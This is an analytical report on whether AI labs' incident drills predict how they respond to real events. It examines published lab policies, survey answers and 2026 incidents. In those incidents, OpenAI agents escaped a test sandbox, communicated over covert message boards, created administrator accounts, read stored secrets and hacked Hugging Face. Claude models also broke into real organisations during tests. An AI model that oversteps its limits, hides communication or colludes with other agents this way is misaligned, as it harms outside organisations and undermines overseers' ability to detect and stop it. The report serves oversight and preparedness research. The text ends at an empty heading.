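# Do AI incident drills predict how a lab responds to a real adversarial event?

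## What is an AI incident drill supposed to show?

An AI incident drill is a planned rehearsal of how an AI laboratory would respond to an emergency, whether an attack on its systems, dangerous misuse of one of its models, or a model acting outside the limits its developers set. The practice comes from hospitals, fire services and computer security teams, which have long rehearsed for emergencies. The companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have begun to do the same. Drills have several uses, and the hardest to justify is using a good performance in a drill to predict a good performance in a real event.

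In a simple hypothetical drill, a lab's security staff plant a test alert in the monitoring system on a Tuesday afternoon. The alert indicates that a model in training has opened a connection to an outside server. The on-call engineer spots it within four minutes and reports it. Management concludes that the lab could stop a real event.

That conclusion depends on several things the drill didn't test. It assumes that a real event would set off an alert, and one this clear. It also assumes that the engineer would have moved as fast with no suspicion of a test, at three on a Sunday morning, with twenty other alerts open. Nobody in the drill had to decide to halt an expensive training run, halt it, or check that it had halted. All of this might have gone well, but the four-minute result isn't evidence either way.

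### What the drill stands in for

The most familiar adversary is an outside intruder. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with industry, government and civil society, describes labs as facing state threats that no company can address alone. Such an intruder may want a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because whoever copies them has the model.

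A lab must also handle a user who gets dangerous help from a model through an ordinary account, without breaking into any system. The user finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets the model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The evidence is mixed in with millions of harmless conversations.

A lab may also have to respond when its own model exceeds its limits and attacks another organisation, even if the model had no plan to escape. On July 30, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests of their hacking skill. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), one model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and took several hundred rows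 of data. Another uploaded malware to a public registry of Python software. Anthropic said that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape its test environment in any of these cases.

The response to any event has five steps, called the response chain: a signal appears, someone recognises what it means, someone decides to act, someone stops the system, and someone verifies the stop. What counts as stopping depends on the event. Stopping an intruder may mean revoking stolen credentials, and stopping a dangerous user may mean closing an account or restricting the model for everybody. Stopping a misbehaving model may require a shutdown, which ends all running copies and uses of the model, including training, internal use and public access.

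A monitoring system that OpenAI introduced after its incident shows how the steps fit together. According to Fortune (2026), the system should alert safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and pause the activity automatically if the alert cannot be resolved in that window. Detection is the signal, the alerted teams handle recognition and decision unless they run out of time, and the pause is the stop. Somebody would still have to verify that the pause had reached every copy of the model.

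Each step depends on the ones before it, so success at one is weak evidence that the whole response would work. In the Anthropic incidents, the first step, detection, failed, and answering alerts quickly would not have helped because there was no alert. The earliest incident happened in April, and Michigan Public reported that neither Anthropic nor the affected companies knew of the hacks before Anthropic's later review. The models had been running without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse. According to PBS, the company found the three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* adds that two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

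### The kinds of exercise

In a tabletop exercise, participants listen to a scenario and say what they would do. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ran one on AI in June 2024, in which more than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated incident in an AI-enabled system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants. Some tabletops begin after the damage is done, when the whole response chain is already over. In October 2026, Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) relayed an Axios report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were rehearsing for a possible backlash from the public and Washington after a disaster.

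In a functional drill, staff carry out part of the plan in real time, usually under simulated conditions. Anthropic promises in its safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), to run exercises for incident scenarios, including pausing training. In a functional drill of that scenario, engineers would work through the pause procedure on a stand-in cluster of machines.

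A game day is a scheduled exercise in which engineers cause real faults in working systems, or attack them, and then respond. A lab might switch off the service that monitors its AI agents and see whether the backup raises the alarm. In a red-team exercise, the organisation assigns people or AI agents, called the red team, to attack its own systems. At an AI lab, the obvious target is the model weights. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. Gekker and colleagues also call for "adversary-calibrated" attacks in their agenda, meaning attacks matched to what a real opponent could do.

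In a no-notice drill, the people being tested don't know when it will happen or what it will involve. For example, on an ordinary night, when only two managers know about the drill, an agent might start copying files out of its sandbox, the isolated computing environment that should keep it away from other systems. Almost any of the other formats can also be run without notice, and red-team exercises often work best that way.

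The formats differ most in how much of the response chain they reach.

| Exercise | Signal | Recognition | Decision | Stop | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | The facilitator supplies it | In discussion | In discussion | In discussion | Seldom comes up |
| Functional drill | Usually skipped | Usually skipped | Yes | Often simulated | Only if the plan includes it |
| Game day | Yes | Yes, by people who expect trouble | Yes | Yes, if the fault calls for it | Yes, if someone checks |
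| Red-team exercise | Yes | Yes | If the defenders notice | Only if play continues that far | Rarely |
| No-notice drill | Depends on the format | Yes, without preparation | Yes, without preparation | Depends on the format | Depends on the format |

The gaps on the left of the functional drill's row come from ordinary practice. Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006) explain in the US standards institute's handbook, *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, that such an exercise often begins with a phone call telling staff that the plan is now active. By then, somebody has already seen and understood the signal. A model objective in the US government's exercise doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), starts at the same point: city staff must issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes "of initial notification".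 A lab that copied this objective could meet it every time and still take three months to detect a real incident.

FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* says that functional exercises usually simulate the movement of people and equipment. The equivalent in an AI lab is the shutdown, which is the most expensive step to carry out for real and so the step most likely to be simulated.

### Labelled and blind injections

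The planted alert in the opening example is an injection, a test event that someone places in a system or scenario to see whether people notice and handle it. This is unrelated to "prompt injection", an attack on a model's instructions. An injection is labelled if the responders know it is a test or can easily tell, for example because the alert names an account called "drill-02" or arrives during the hour scheduled for exercises. It is blind if they cannot distinguish it from a real event until the exercise ends.

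Standard practice favours telling participants that they are in a drill. Under the American doctrine, planners clearly mark documents and messages as exercise material, and Grance and colleagues advise planners to invite participants in writing and brief them beforehand. Marking matters because an unmarked message about a chemical spill could lead to real ambulances being sent. A no-notice drill is therefore not necessarily blind, since participants who had no warning may still recognise it as a drill from the first line of the first message.

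Physicists have probably thought harder about this distinction than anyone in emergency planning. LIGO, a pair of American gravitational-wave detectors, has used both ordinary and blind injections. Evans explains in *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain*, an internal technical note, that ordinary injections are carefully recorded in public so that nobody mistakes them for a discovery. They test the instrument and the software. Blind injections enter the data in the same way but are kept off the public record, because they also test "the human parts of the detection process", and that test only works on people who don't know about the injection.

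The best-known of these blind injections, nicknamed the Big Dog, occupied the LIGO and Virgo teams for six months, according to an account in Nautilus by scientists who worked on it. They checked the hardware, built new analysis tools and agonised over the title of the discovery paper. Fairhurst recounts in *The Big Dog “GW event”!* that management revealed the signal was fake only after the collaboration had approved the paper. An injection labelled as fake could not have shown whether roughly a thousand cautious people would commit to a discovery claim. Recognition and decision are the parts of the chain on which a lab most needs evidence. The comparison is limited because a lab may have minutes where the physicists had half a year, and because an adversary, unlike a gravitational wave, can try to hide.

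Blind tests can also lead people to mistake a real event for a test. Evans records that when a real gravitational wave reached the detectors in September 2015, many of the scientists who knew of it, and perhaps all of them, assumed at first that it was another fake. A lab under attack could lose the first hour to the same assumption. Claude models made a similar mistake in the Anthropic incidents. Their prompt said they were in a simulation with no internet access, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that they went on to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

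Investigators can also mistake a test for a real event. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) reanalysed old LIGO data and found what looked like two neutron stars merging in 2007. Noise would produce a signal that clear less than once in a billion years, but this one was a test injection that nobody had entered in the records. A lab that plants blind injections in its monitoring logs needs a complete, sealed list of them, or its investigators could spend a week on an unrecorded test.

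### Training, finding faults, measuring

The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) treats "what is the exercise for?" as the most important question a planner can ask. There are at least three good answers: to train people, to find faults in a plan, and to measure readiness. UK government guidance on business continuity has much the same list, under the names training, validation and testing. In *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014) drew on more than seventy public health exercises that they had designed and evaluated. They found that nearly all organisations pursued several purposes at once, including showing a supervisor or regulator that they were capable.

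Trainers help people who get stuck, which is sensible for teaching but makes a training drill a poor measure of what people would do unaided. Under the American doctrine, facilitators remind tabletop players that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment". Grance and colleagues recommend in their handbook that each scripted message prompt a player towards an action that meets one of the exercise's objectives.

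Designing an exercise to find faults biases the score downward. The Cabinet Office warns that an exercise that shows a plan to be perfect was probably wasted, because something else needed the attention more. A planner who follows that advice picks the hardest scenario available, so the failure rate in the exercise will overstate how often the organisation would fail in the events it is likely to face. Measuring performance requires scenarios that represent those likely events, no coaching, and the same scoring every time.

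The planted alert may still have been useful. The engineer learned whom to call, and perhaps the team discovered that the number in the plan was two years out of date. The mistake was to treat the result as a measurement as well. Some organisers guard against this. A sample tabletop report from the UK government states that the exercise did not assess anyone's competence and involved no live play. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* was also exploratory and mainly looked for ways to share information and for weak points in response plans, so a company's attendance is not evidence that it could shut a model down.

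### Realism gap and predictive validity

The realism gap and predictive validity help in judging a drill as a measurement. The realism gap is the difference in performance between a drill and a comparable real event. If a team needs 4 minutes to recognise a planted alert and 40 to recognise a real one, the gap is 36 minutes. Predictive validity is how well drill scores predict performance in later real events.

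A drill's realism gap and its predictive validity can vary independently. Suppose three teams take 4, 8 and 12 minutes in drills and 40, 80 and 120 minutes in real events. The realism gap is large, but predictive validity is perfect because each real time is ten times the drill time. If the real times are instead 12, 4 and 8 minutes, the average is the same as in the drills, but the team that was fastest in the drill is now the slowest, and a manager who relied on the drill would have put the wrong people on call. A lab would prefer a small gap, but it can plan around a large one if it knows the size and the size stays steady.

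The usual way to achieve both is to make the drill realistic. Savoia and colleagues accept an exercise as a proxy for a real emergency only if it represents well what could happen in one, and the practitioners on their expert panel agreed that decisions change when senior people are absent. So at a lab, whoever has the authority to halt a major training run should take part in the drill, rather than have a deputy play the part. Still, a realistic exercise is only a plausible predictor until someone compares an organisation's drill scores with how it later responded to a real event.

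Few drill results can be compared with a response to a real event. Savoia and colleagues' paper covers seventy exercises but leaves predictive validity outside its scope. They point out that large emergencies are too rare to supply much data, and that many agencies don't share their exercise results for fear of public criticism. AI labs now have a few real events to compare with, though not all of them are suitable. Anthropic paused some of its training after the 2026 incidents and told Axios that it did so to gain time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The company made that decision deliberately after the incidents, so the pause doesn't show how fast it would halt a model during an attack.

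## What do AI labs rehearse, and how much have they published?

AI labs have published promises to hold drills, plans for handling incidents and short answers to an outside survey, but almost nothing about how a drill went. Outsiders can now study the 2026 incidents in some detail, but they have no drill results to compare with them.

### Three scenarios and a promise

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on models that could cause severe harm. In it, the company made an early commitment to hold safety drills at least once a year to build "muscle memory". A drill can serve that training purpose even if nobody scores it.

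Anthropic was more specific. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, named three situations that called for internal procedures:

- pausing training because a model had reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company required stronger protections
- responding to a security incident involving model weights
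- responding to severe jailbreaks or other vulnerabilities in a released model, if necessary by restricting access to it

Anthropic then promised to "run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios".

None of the three scenarios deals with a model that exceeds its limits and attacks somebody else. The weights scenario involves an outside intruder, and the jailbreak scenario involves a dangerous user. The training pause seems closest, but a drill for it would rehearse a decision that managers can see coming. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have paused because measurements showed that a model in training was as capable as one that already needed tighter security, and it planned to warn staff in advance that such pauses might happen. Anthropic could have run all three exercises without a fault and still had no practice at the kind of event that began in April 2026, when one of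 its models broke into a real organisation and no alert went off. The list was only a set of examples, so the company may have rehearsed other scenarios.

### What became of the promises

Anthropic replaced the policy with a complete rewrite, version 3.0, in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, three weeks before the company disclosed the break-ins. It keeps most of the old governance commitments, including the officer in charge of the policy, the channel for reporting violations and the yearly outside review. It no longer includes the commitment on readiness or the promise of exercises.

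Anthropic most likely removed the promise in February. Its changelog describes that month's version of the policy only as a comprehensive rewrite, with a link to a summary, and the notes on the four later revisions deal with other matters. The removal attracted little notice. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund discuss six changes in the February version and don't mention exercises. Their main worry was that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

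The two losses may be connected. When reaching a threshold could force a pause, it made sense to practise pausing. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only in a few situations that depend on what its competitors are doing, although it stresses in its version history that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should (Anthropic, 2026). This would explain why Anthropic dropped the first scenario but not why it dropped the other two, since a thief can still steal weights and a user can still find a jailbreak.

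The promise may also have moved to Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which now addresses the company's legal duties, or to procedures that the company keeps private. Anthropic says the framework covers how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Even so, the main policy no longer contains a commitment to exercises that an outside reviewer could check. Roughly once a year, a reviewer checks whether Anthropic has kept that policy's main procedural commitments. Under version 2.2, the reviewer could have checked whether the exercises took place, but not how well participants did, because the review doesn't cover outcomes.

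Some goals in Anthropic's new policy involve testing. The company wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. This standard is more demanding than a promise to hold exercises because it compares the company's testers with people it doesn't direct. Anthropic also aims to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for threats, including misbehaviour by its own models. Both goals would help with the early steps of the response chain, finding weaknesses and producing signals, but wouldn't show whether anyone at Anthropic would halt a model in the middle of the night.

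OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* once called for yearly drills, but its second version (2025) has no heading on drills or emergencies. It is mostly about which capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they require. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards to the company's top leadership, which can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This rule is well worth rehearsing, since a drill could measure how long that process takes when a model is already misbehaving. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, so the 2025 text is a guide only to its policy before the Hugging Face incident.

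OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines the company's plan for responding to AI safety incidents. A signal can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as an incident, judge its severity and notify the right teams, and response teams investigate and contain it. Afterwards the company looks for the root cause and holds a review "if needed". OpenAI doesn't mention verifying that containment has worked or rehearsing the plan. It does list red teaming and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, among the ways it checks its security.

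### The exercises that have come to light

The exercise with the most public detail is a June 2024 tabletop run by CISA, a US government agency, not by a lab. It dealt mainly with sharing information.

The October 2026 Axios report "Scoop: AI companies plot 'the day after'" covers the labs' planning for a backlash. That planning is largely political, but it has some value, since executives who have already decided what to tell the government may find it easier to act early. OpenAI also described tabletop exercises, in which teams discuss scenarios, though what people say in a discussion may differ from what they do in an emergency.

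Live security tests probably come closer to a real attack, and Anthropic has at least published plans for them. In October 2024, it said it intended to simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders and through a software supplier. It also planned to plant fake model weights in its systems as bait to reveal intrusions. Such bait can also test the defenders if a red team takes it and the company measures how quickly security staff react. Anthropic called these plans non-binding and gave no results.

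Labs say far more about one type of real event, the misuse of their models by hostile groups. OpenAI has reported since February 2024 on groups it caught, and Anthropic published similar reports in March and August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI's reports name the groups, describe their tactics and count the accounts it banned. The reports show that the company can recognise and stop some dangerous users, but they cover only users it caught. Without knowing how many went unnoticed, a reader can't work out a detection rate to compare with a drill.

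### Which companies report a live drill

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, is the one outside body that has put the question to several labs in the same words. Twice a year it grades AI companies on safety, partly on the basis of a survey that they fill in themselves. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, companies could tick any of five elements of emergency response that they had put in place:

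- a tested ability to return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours
- a tested ability to tighten safeguards or restrict what a model can do worldwide
- at least one "full live emergency response drill/simulation" in the past 12 months
- a written emergency plan with a named commander and a duty roster that covers day and night
- agreed contacts and a 24-hour procedure for reaching government agencies

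The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, repeated the question. Only Z.ai, a Chinese lab also known as Zhipu, ticked the box for a live drill in either survey. It also ticked the other four boxes.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Reported a live drill | Reported a live drill |
| OpenAI | Described its response capabilities and named no drill | Much the same answer |
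| Anthropic | Referred to its policy and transparency pages | Referred to the same, and to its compliance framework |
| Google DeepMind | No answer to this question | No answer to this question |
| xAI | No answer to this question | Did not take part |
| Meta | Did not take part | No answer to this question |

Z.ai's answer doesn't show that it is the best prepared. The Future of Life Institute gave it a D- overall and an F for risk assessment in the July edition, against a C+ in both for Anthropic, and noted that it has no published safety framework. The reviewers did credit Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". But Z.ai only ticked a box, and "Drill/simulation" could mean that engineers took a model offline or only simulated doing so. The survey didn't ask what the scenario was, whether staff knew about it beforehand or whether the response worked.

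A missing tick also doesn't mean that a company held no drill. OpenAI wrote a long answer instead of ticking boxes, and its later remarks to Axios show that it does run exercises of some kind. In both surveys, it cited a real event as evidence. It had rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model after finding that the update made the model too flattering. In one way this is better evidence than a drill, because OpenAI withdrew a model that people were using. But it was an easy case, because nobody was hiding the problem or fighting the rollback, and OpenAI could restore an older version. A stolen or misbehaving model might require a full shutdown instead. The example was also older by the second survey. OpenAI told the institute in 2025 that it had used the rollback "within the last year", and in 2026 it changed the phrase to "last year".

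Anthropic's answer shows that citing a policy can establish little. In December 2025 the company referred readers to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which then included a commitment to run exercises. In 2026 it gave nearly the same answer and cited the same policy, but the policy had been rewritten and no longer included that commitment.

The survey has no information on Google DeepMind's drills. The Future of Life Institute did examine the company's plans for keeping control of its models, and called them an early sketch without technical details. The passages it quotes from version 3.0 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are about detecting problems, which people would still have to respond to. DeepMind proposes to have an automated monitor read a model's written reasoning once the model can reason well enough to undermine human control. It adds that a model might later reason in ways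 no monitor can follow, and that how to deal with this is still being researched.

### What the law requires

New laws have pushed labs to write plans and report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, the largest developers' duties include publishing safety frameworks and reporting critical incidents. Anthropic, which supported the law, describes it similarly and also lists protection for whistleblowers. Neither account mentions a duty to hold drills. New York's RAISE Act also calls for published safety protocols and incident reports. Williams and Freund note that the labs' own voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for both state laws and the European rules.

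The European Union's Code of Practice has the most detailed timetable for reporting incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Commitment 9, signatories must look for serious incidents in outside sources such as the press and research papers, and give users a clear way to report them. They must notify the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that. They must also keep the records for at least five years. A company could meet all these duties without practising a response.

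The laws have still had an effect. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI has since published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy the Californian and European rules and which includes a reporting procedure. A legal duty to hold drills might work in the same way, although a company could meet a loosely worded requirement with a short discussion.

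The European reports could also be useful for judging drills. Each must include a timeline of the incident, the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. An investigator would need these facts to work out how long a lab took to notice a real event, decide what to do and stop it. But the reports go to the authorities, who have no matching record of how the same lab performed in drills.

### The missing details

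No lab appears to have published a drill's scenario, how much notice staff had, how long each step took or what went wrong. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, a list that doesn't explicitly include lessons from drills.

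Labs have a fair reason for some of this secrecy, because attackers could use a detailed account of a failed drill to learn which alarms go unanswered. Publishing the number of drills in a year, how much notice staff received, or whether anyone actually stopped a model would not expose such weaknesses. Anthropic has published small failures in other areas. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days late. It has given no comparable account of the exercises it promised in 2025 and has not disclosed the date of any.

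## How did detection and shutdown work in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

Labs have published almost nothing about their drills, but OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 2026 describes its response to a real event in detail. The report gives dates, and for some days exact times, for what OpenAI's AI agents did and how its staff reacted.

The agents were copies of OpenAI models, mainly an unreleased research model, taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox without internet access and left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' maximum capability. It intended the agents to work alone, but they turned an internal service for distributing software into a message board, found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’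 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three researchers from outside OpenAI, about 1,200 agents used the main message board in July and about 700 of them joined the attack.

### From the first sighting to the last checkpoint

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the June alert |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | About 32 before |
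| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required | 0 |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software service, and took it offline | 8 |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations | 10 |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | 14 to 16 |
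| July 19 | A new alert arrived, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs | 22 |
| July 20 | OpenAI had blocked all new runs, and linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach | 23 |
| July 23 | Reported shutdown of all workloads using the model family | 26 |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved | 28 |
| July 29 | OpenAI had found one more checkpoint from the family, and shut it down | 32 |

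From July 20, no new run could start. If that counts as the stop, it came 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after the first sighting. The last known checkpoint stayed available for another nine days.

The first signals came early enough to be useful. People saw the agents breaking their limits more than six weeks before the breach, and the June alert came within a day of the agents taking administrator control of the software service. The weak steps were recognising what the signals meant, deciding to act, and shutting the agents down completely.

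Detection later failed when agents regained internet access on July 8 and no alert led OpenAI to them until July 19, so OpenAI missed the whole attack on Hugging Face. In its first disclosure, OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised the agents were its own. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

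The earlier mistakes partly caused that silence. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), pointed out that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the software service and still did not add monitoring that would catch them doing it again.

### "Only an evaluation"

OpenAI has disclosed little about the late-May sighting and has not said which team made it or whom that team told. WIRED concluded that the discovery apparently never reached the appropriate safety and security leaders.

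On June 27, responders investigated an unusual scan of the research network and linked it to an ExploitGym run. They also saw that agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route to other machines. The responders had most of the important facts, but the on-call staff still advised letting the run continue.

OpenAI hasn't published its responders' reasons. The most likely one is that ExploitGym exists to make models hack things. A network scan by an unknown machine is alarming, but a scan by a hacking test looks expected, so the responders may have felt that their investigation was finished once they found the source. But that only established who was scanning, and the agents had no permission to scan there. Unlike the LIGO scientists who mistook a real gravitational wave for a planted one, OpenAI's responders knew that the activity was real, but they seem to have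 thought it mattered less because it came from a test.

The same attitude had already weakened detection. OpenAI used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning, known as chain of thought, on many training runs and most of its internal coding work. It did not run them on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report.

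This can't be the whole explanation, because the July 19 alert also led back to ExploitGym and responders began stopping the runs that same day, though by then the evidence was much worse. The on-call staff in June may also have been unsure whether they had the authority to stop a run, which OpenAI has since promised to clarify. There was also pressure to keep testing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring during tests, and that the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that models could come out on time. Nobody has shown that this exchange influenced the June decision, but on-call staff at a company with those priorities would have had reason to hesitate before halting an evaluation.

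By July 5 the activity was much harder to dismiss. The agents had used the software service so heavily that it crashed late on July 4, and during the recovery responders found that it had been compromised at administrator level. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. The repair was quick, but it covered only the service, and the models that had broken into it resumed running on July 7.

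The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. WIRED reported that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, later wrote, "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". The rebuild wiped the board only as a side effect. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's executives had described a more deliberate response at the Black Hat security conference in early August, saying that the company had discovered the messages, shut down the operation and revoked the agents' ability to post.

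A check on July 6 would have suggested that the repair had worked, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed that day. But agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, less than 48 hours after the rebuild, and they had a new message board by that afternoon. Stopping the June run would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which came from runs that began on or after July 7. The company would also have had to keep the evaluations switched off until it understood what the agents had been doing.

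### Nineteen July and after

The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took full control of a machine underneath their test environment and created a new administrator account. The earliest of these compromises in OpenAI's timeline came at 14:43. OpenAI now expects a pause within half an hour of an alert when staff cannot rule out a severe problem, and such a pause would probably have prevented these compromises.

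Besides stopping the runs, responders in the first hours of July 20 ended six workloads that agents had set up for themselves, disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI recognised its part in the Hugging Face breach only that day, with Hugging Face's help. OpenAI staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they called Hugging Face, it said that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen an OpenAI address in its own investigation.

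The records of the shutdown are not entirely consistent. If every workload using the model family had ended by July 23, it is unclear what OpenAI still had to stop on July 25. Part of the answer may be that the second order also covered models derived from the first one. The checkpoint found by July 29 is harder to explain because it belonged to the same family. It had little traffic, which may be why nobody noticed it sooner. The full shutdown therefore took up to ten days from the July 19 alert, and OpenAI had believed it was complete well before then.

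### What a labelled injection would have exposed

If OpenAI had planted a labelled injection in mid-June, such as a fake alert about a network scan, the on-call staff would very probably have passed. Such a drill best measures whether staff notice an alert and trace it to its source, and they did both with the real one. The failure was the judgement that the activity did not justify stopping an evaluation. Deciding to stop is easy in a labelled drill, because staff know that the planners want a response and that halting an imaginary run delays nobody's work.

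Frequent labelled drills might have made the June mistake more likely. Staff learn from them that an alert needs no further action if it came from a test, and on June 27 the responders found that a real alert had come from a test. No evidence shows that OpenAI's staff had learned this from drills, but a lab that runs both hacking evaluations and labelled drills should expect staff to confuse the two.

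The result of a drill would also have depended on which alert it copied. A drill that closely copied the July 19 alert might have led to a stop in about five and a half hours, while a close copy of the June alert might have led to no stop. Because the company responded in both ways within a month, a single drill, however realistic, would have poorly predicted one of the two responses.

A labelled injection would also have missed the breakdown in communication. One team saw the message board in May, responders saw it again in June, and the leaders in charge on July 5 knew of neither sighting. An injected alert normally arrives all at once, to people who are expecting it. The planners would have had to give one clue to a research team and another to the security team weeks later, and see whether anybody put them together. The clues would also have had to be unlabelled, because both teams would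 have known to pass on a labelled one.

Labelled drills are better at exposing practical gaps, such as a missing shutdown tool or a checkpoint left out of the inventory, because knowing about the test doesn't help staff get around them. After the incident, OpenAI set out to build tools for halting evaluations across the company and to define which teams must respond. A labelled drill could have revealed the need for both if it had continued past the alert and required staff to stop a real workload. It could also have revealed the forgotten checkpoint if someone had searched independently for surviving copies.

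IANS's advisers recommend deciding in advance when an agent's odd behaviour counts as an incident. They also want companies to update their exercises to include agents that pursue a legitimate goal in unintended ways. A written threshold would have helped on June 27, when staff had to decide for themselves whether a hacking test had gone too far.

### OpenAI's defence and the outside reviews

OpenAI makes several reasonable points in its defence. It left the safeguards off deliberately, because a test with them on would have understated what the models could do. It had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and says such behaviour didn't fit its existing categories of safety or security incident. It also reports no impact on its own customers'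 data, although the agents did take private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it made the connection, and told the public the next day.

Novelty is a fair excuse for the team that saw a strange message in May, but a weaker one for restarting the evaluations on July 7, two days after OpenAI found that agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure. OpenAI seems undecided about whether it was at fault for not responding sooner. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day it writes "should have".

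Outsiders have not been able to check much of this. The METR team spent six days at OpenAI's offices and focused on what the agents did between July 7 and 13. Its review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or the later compromise of OpenAI's systems, which set off the July 19 alert. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm it. The dates given for the response therefore come mainly from OpenAI's account, though the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate the key findings.

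The reviewers could not have set wider terms on their own. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, says in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) that groups like METR depend on the labs for access and need to stay on good terms with them. METR's researchers write that they knew they risked discouraging labs from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

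### The German wiki

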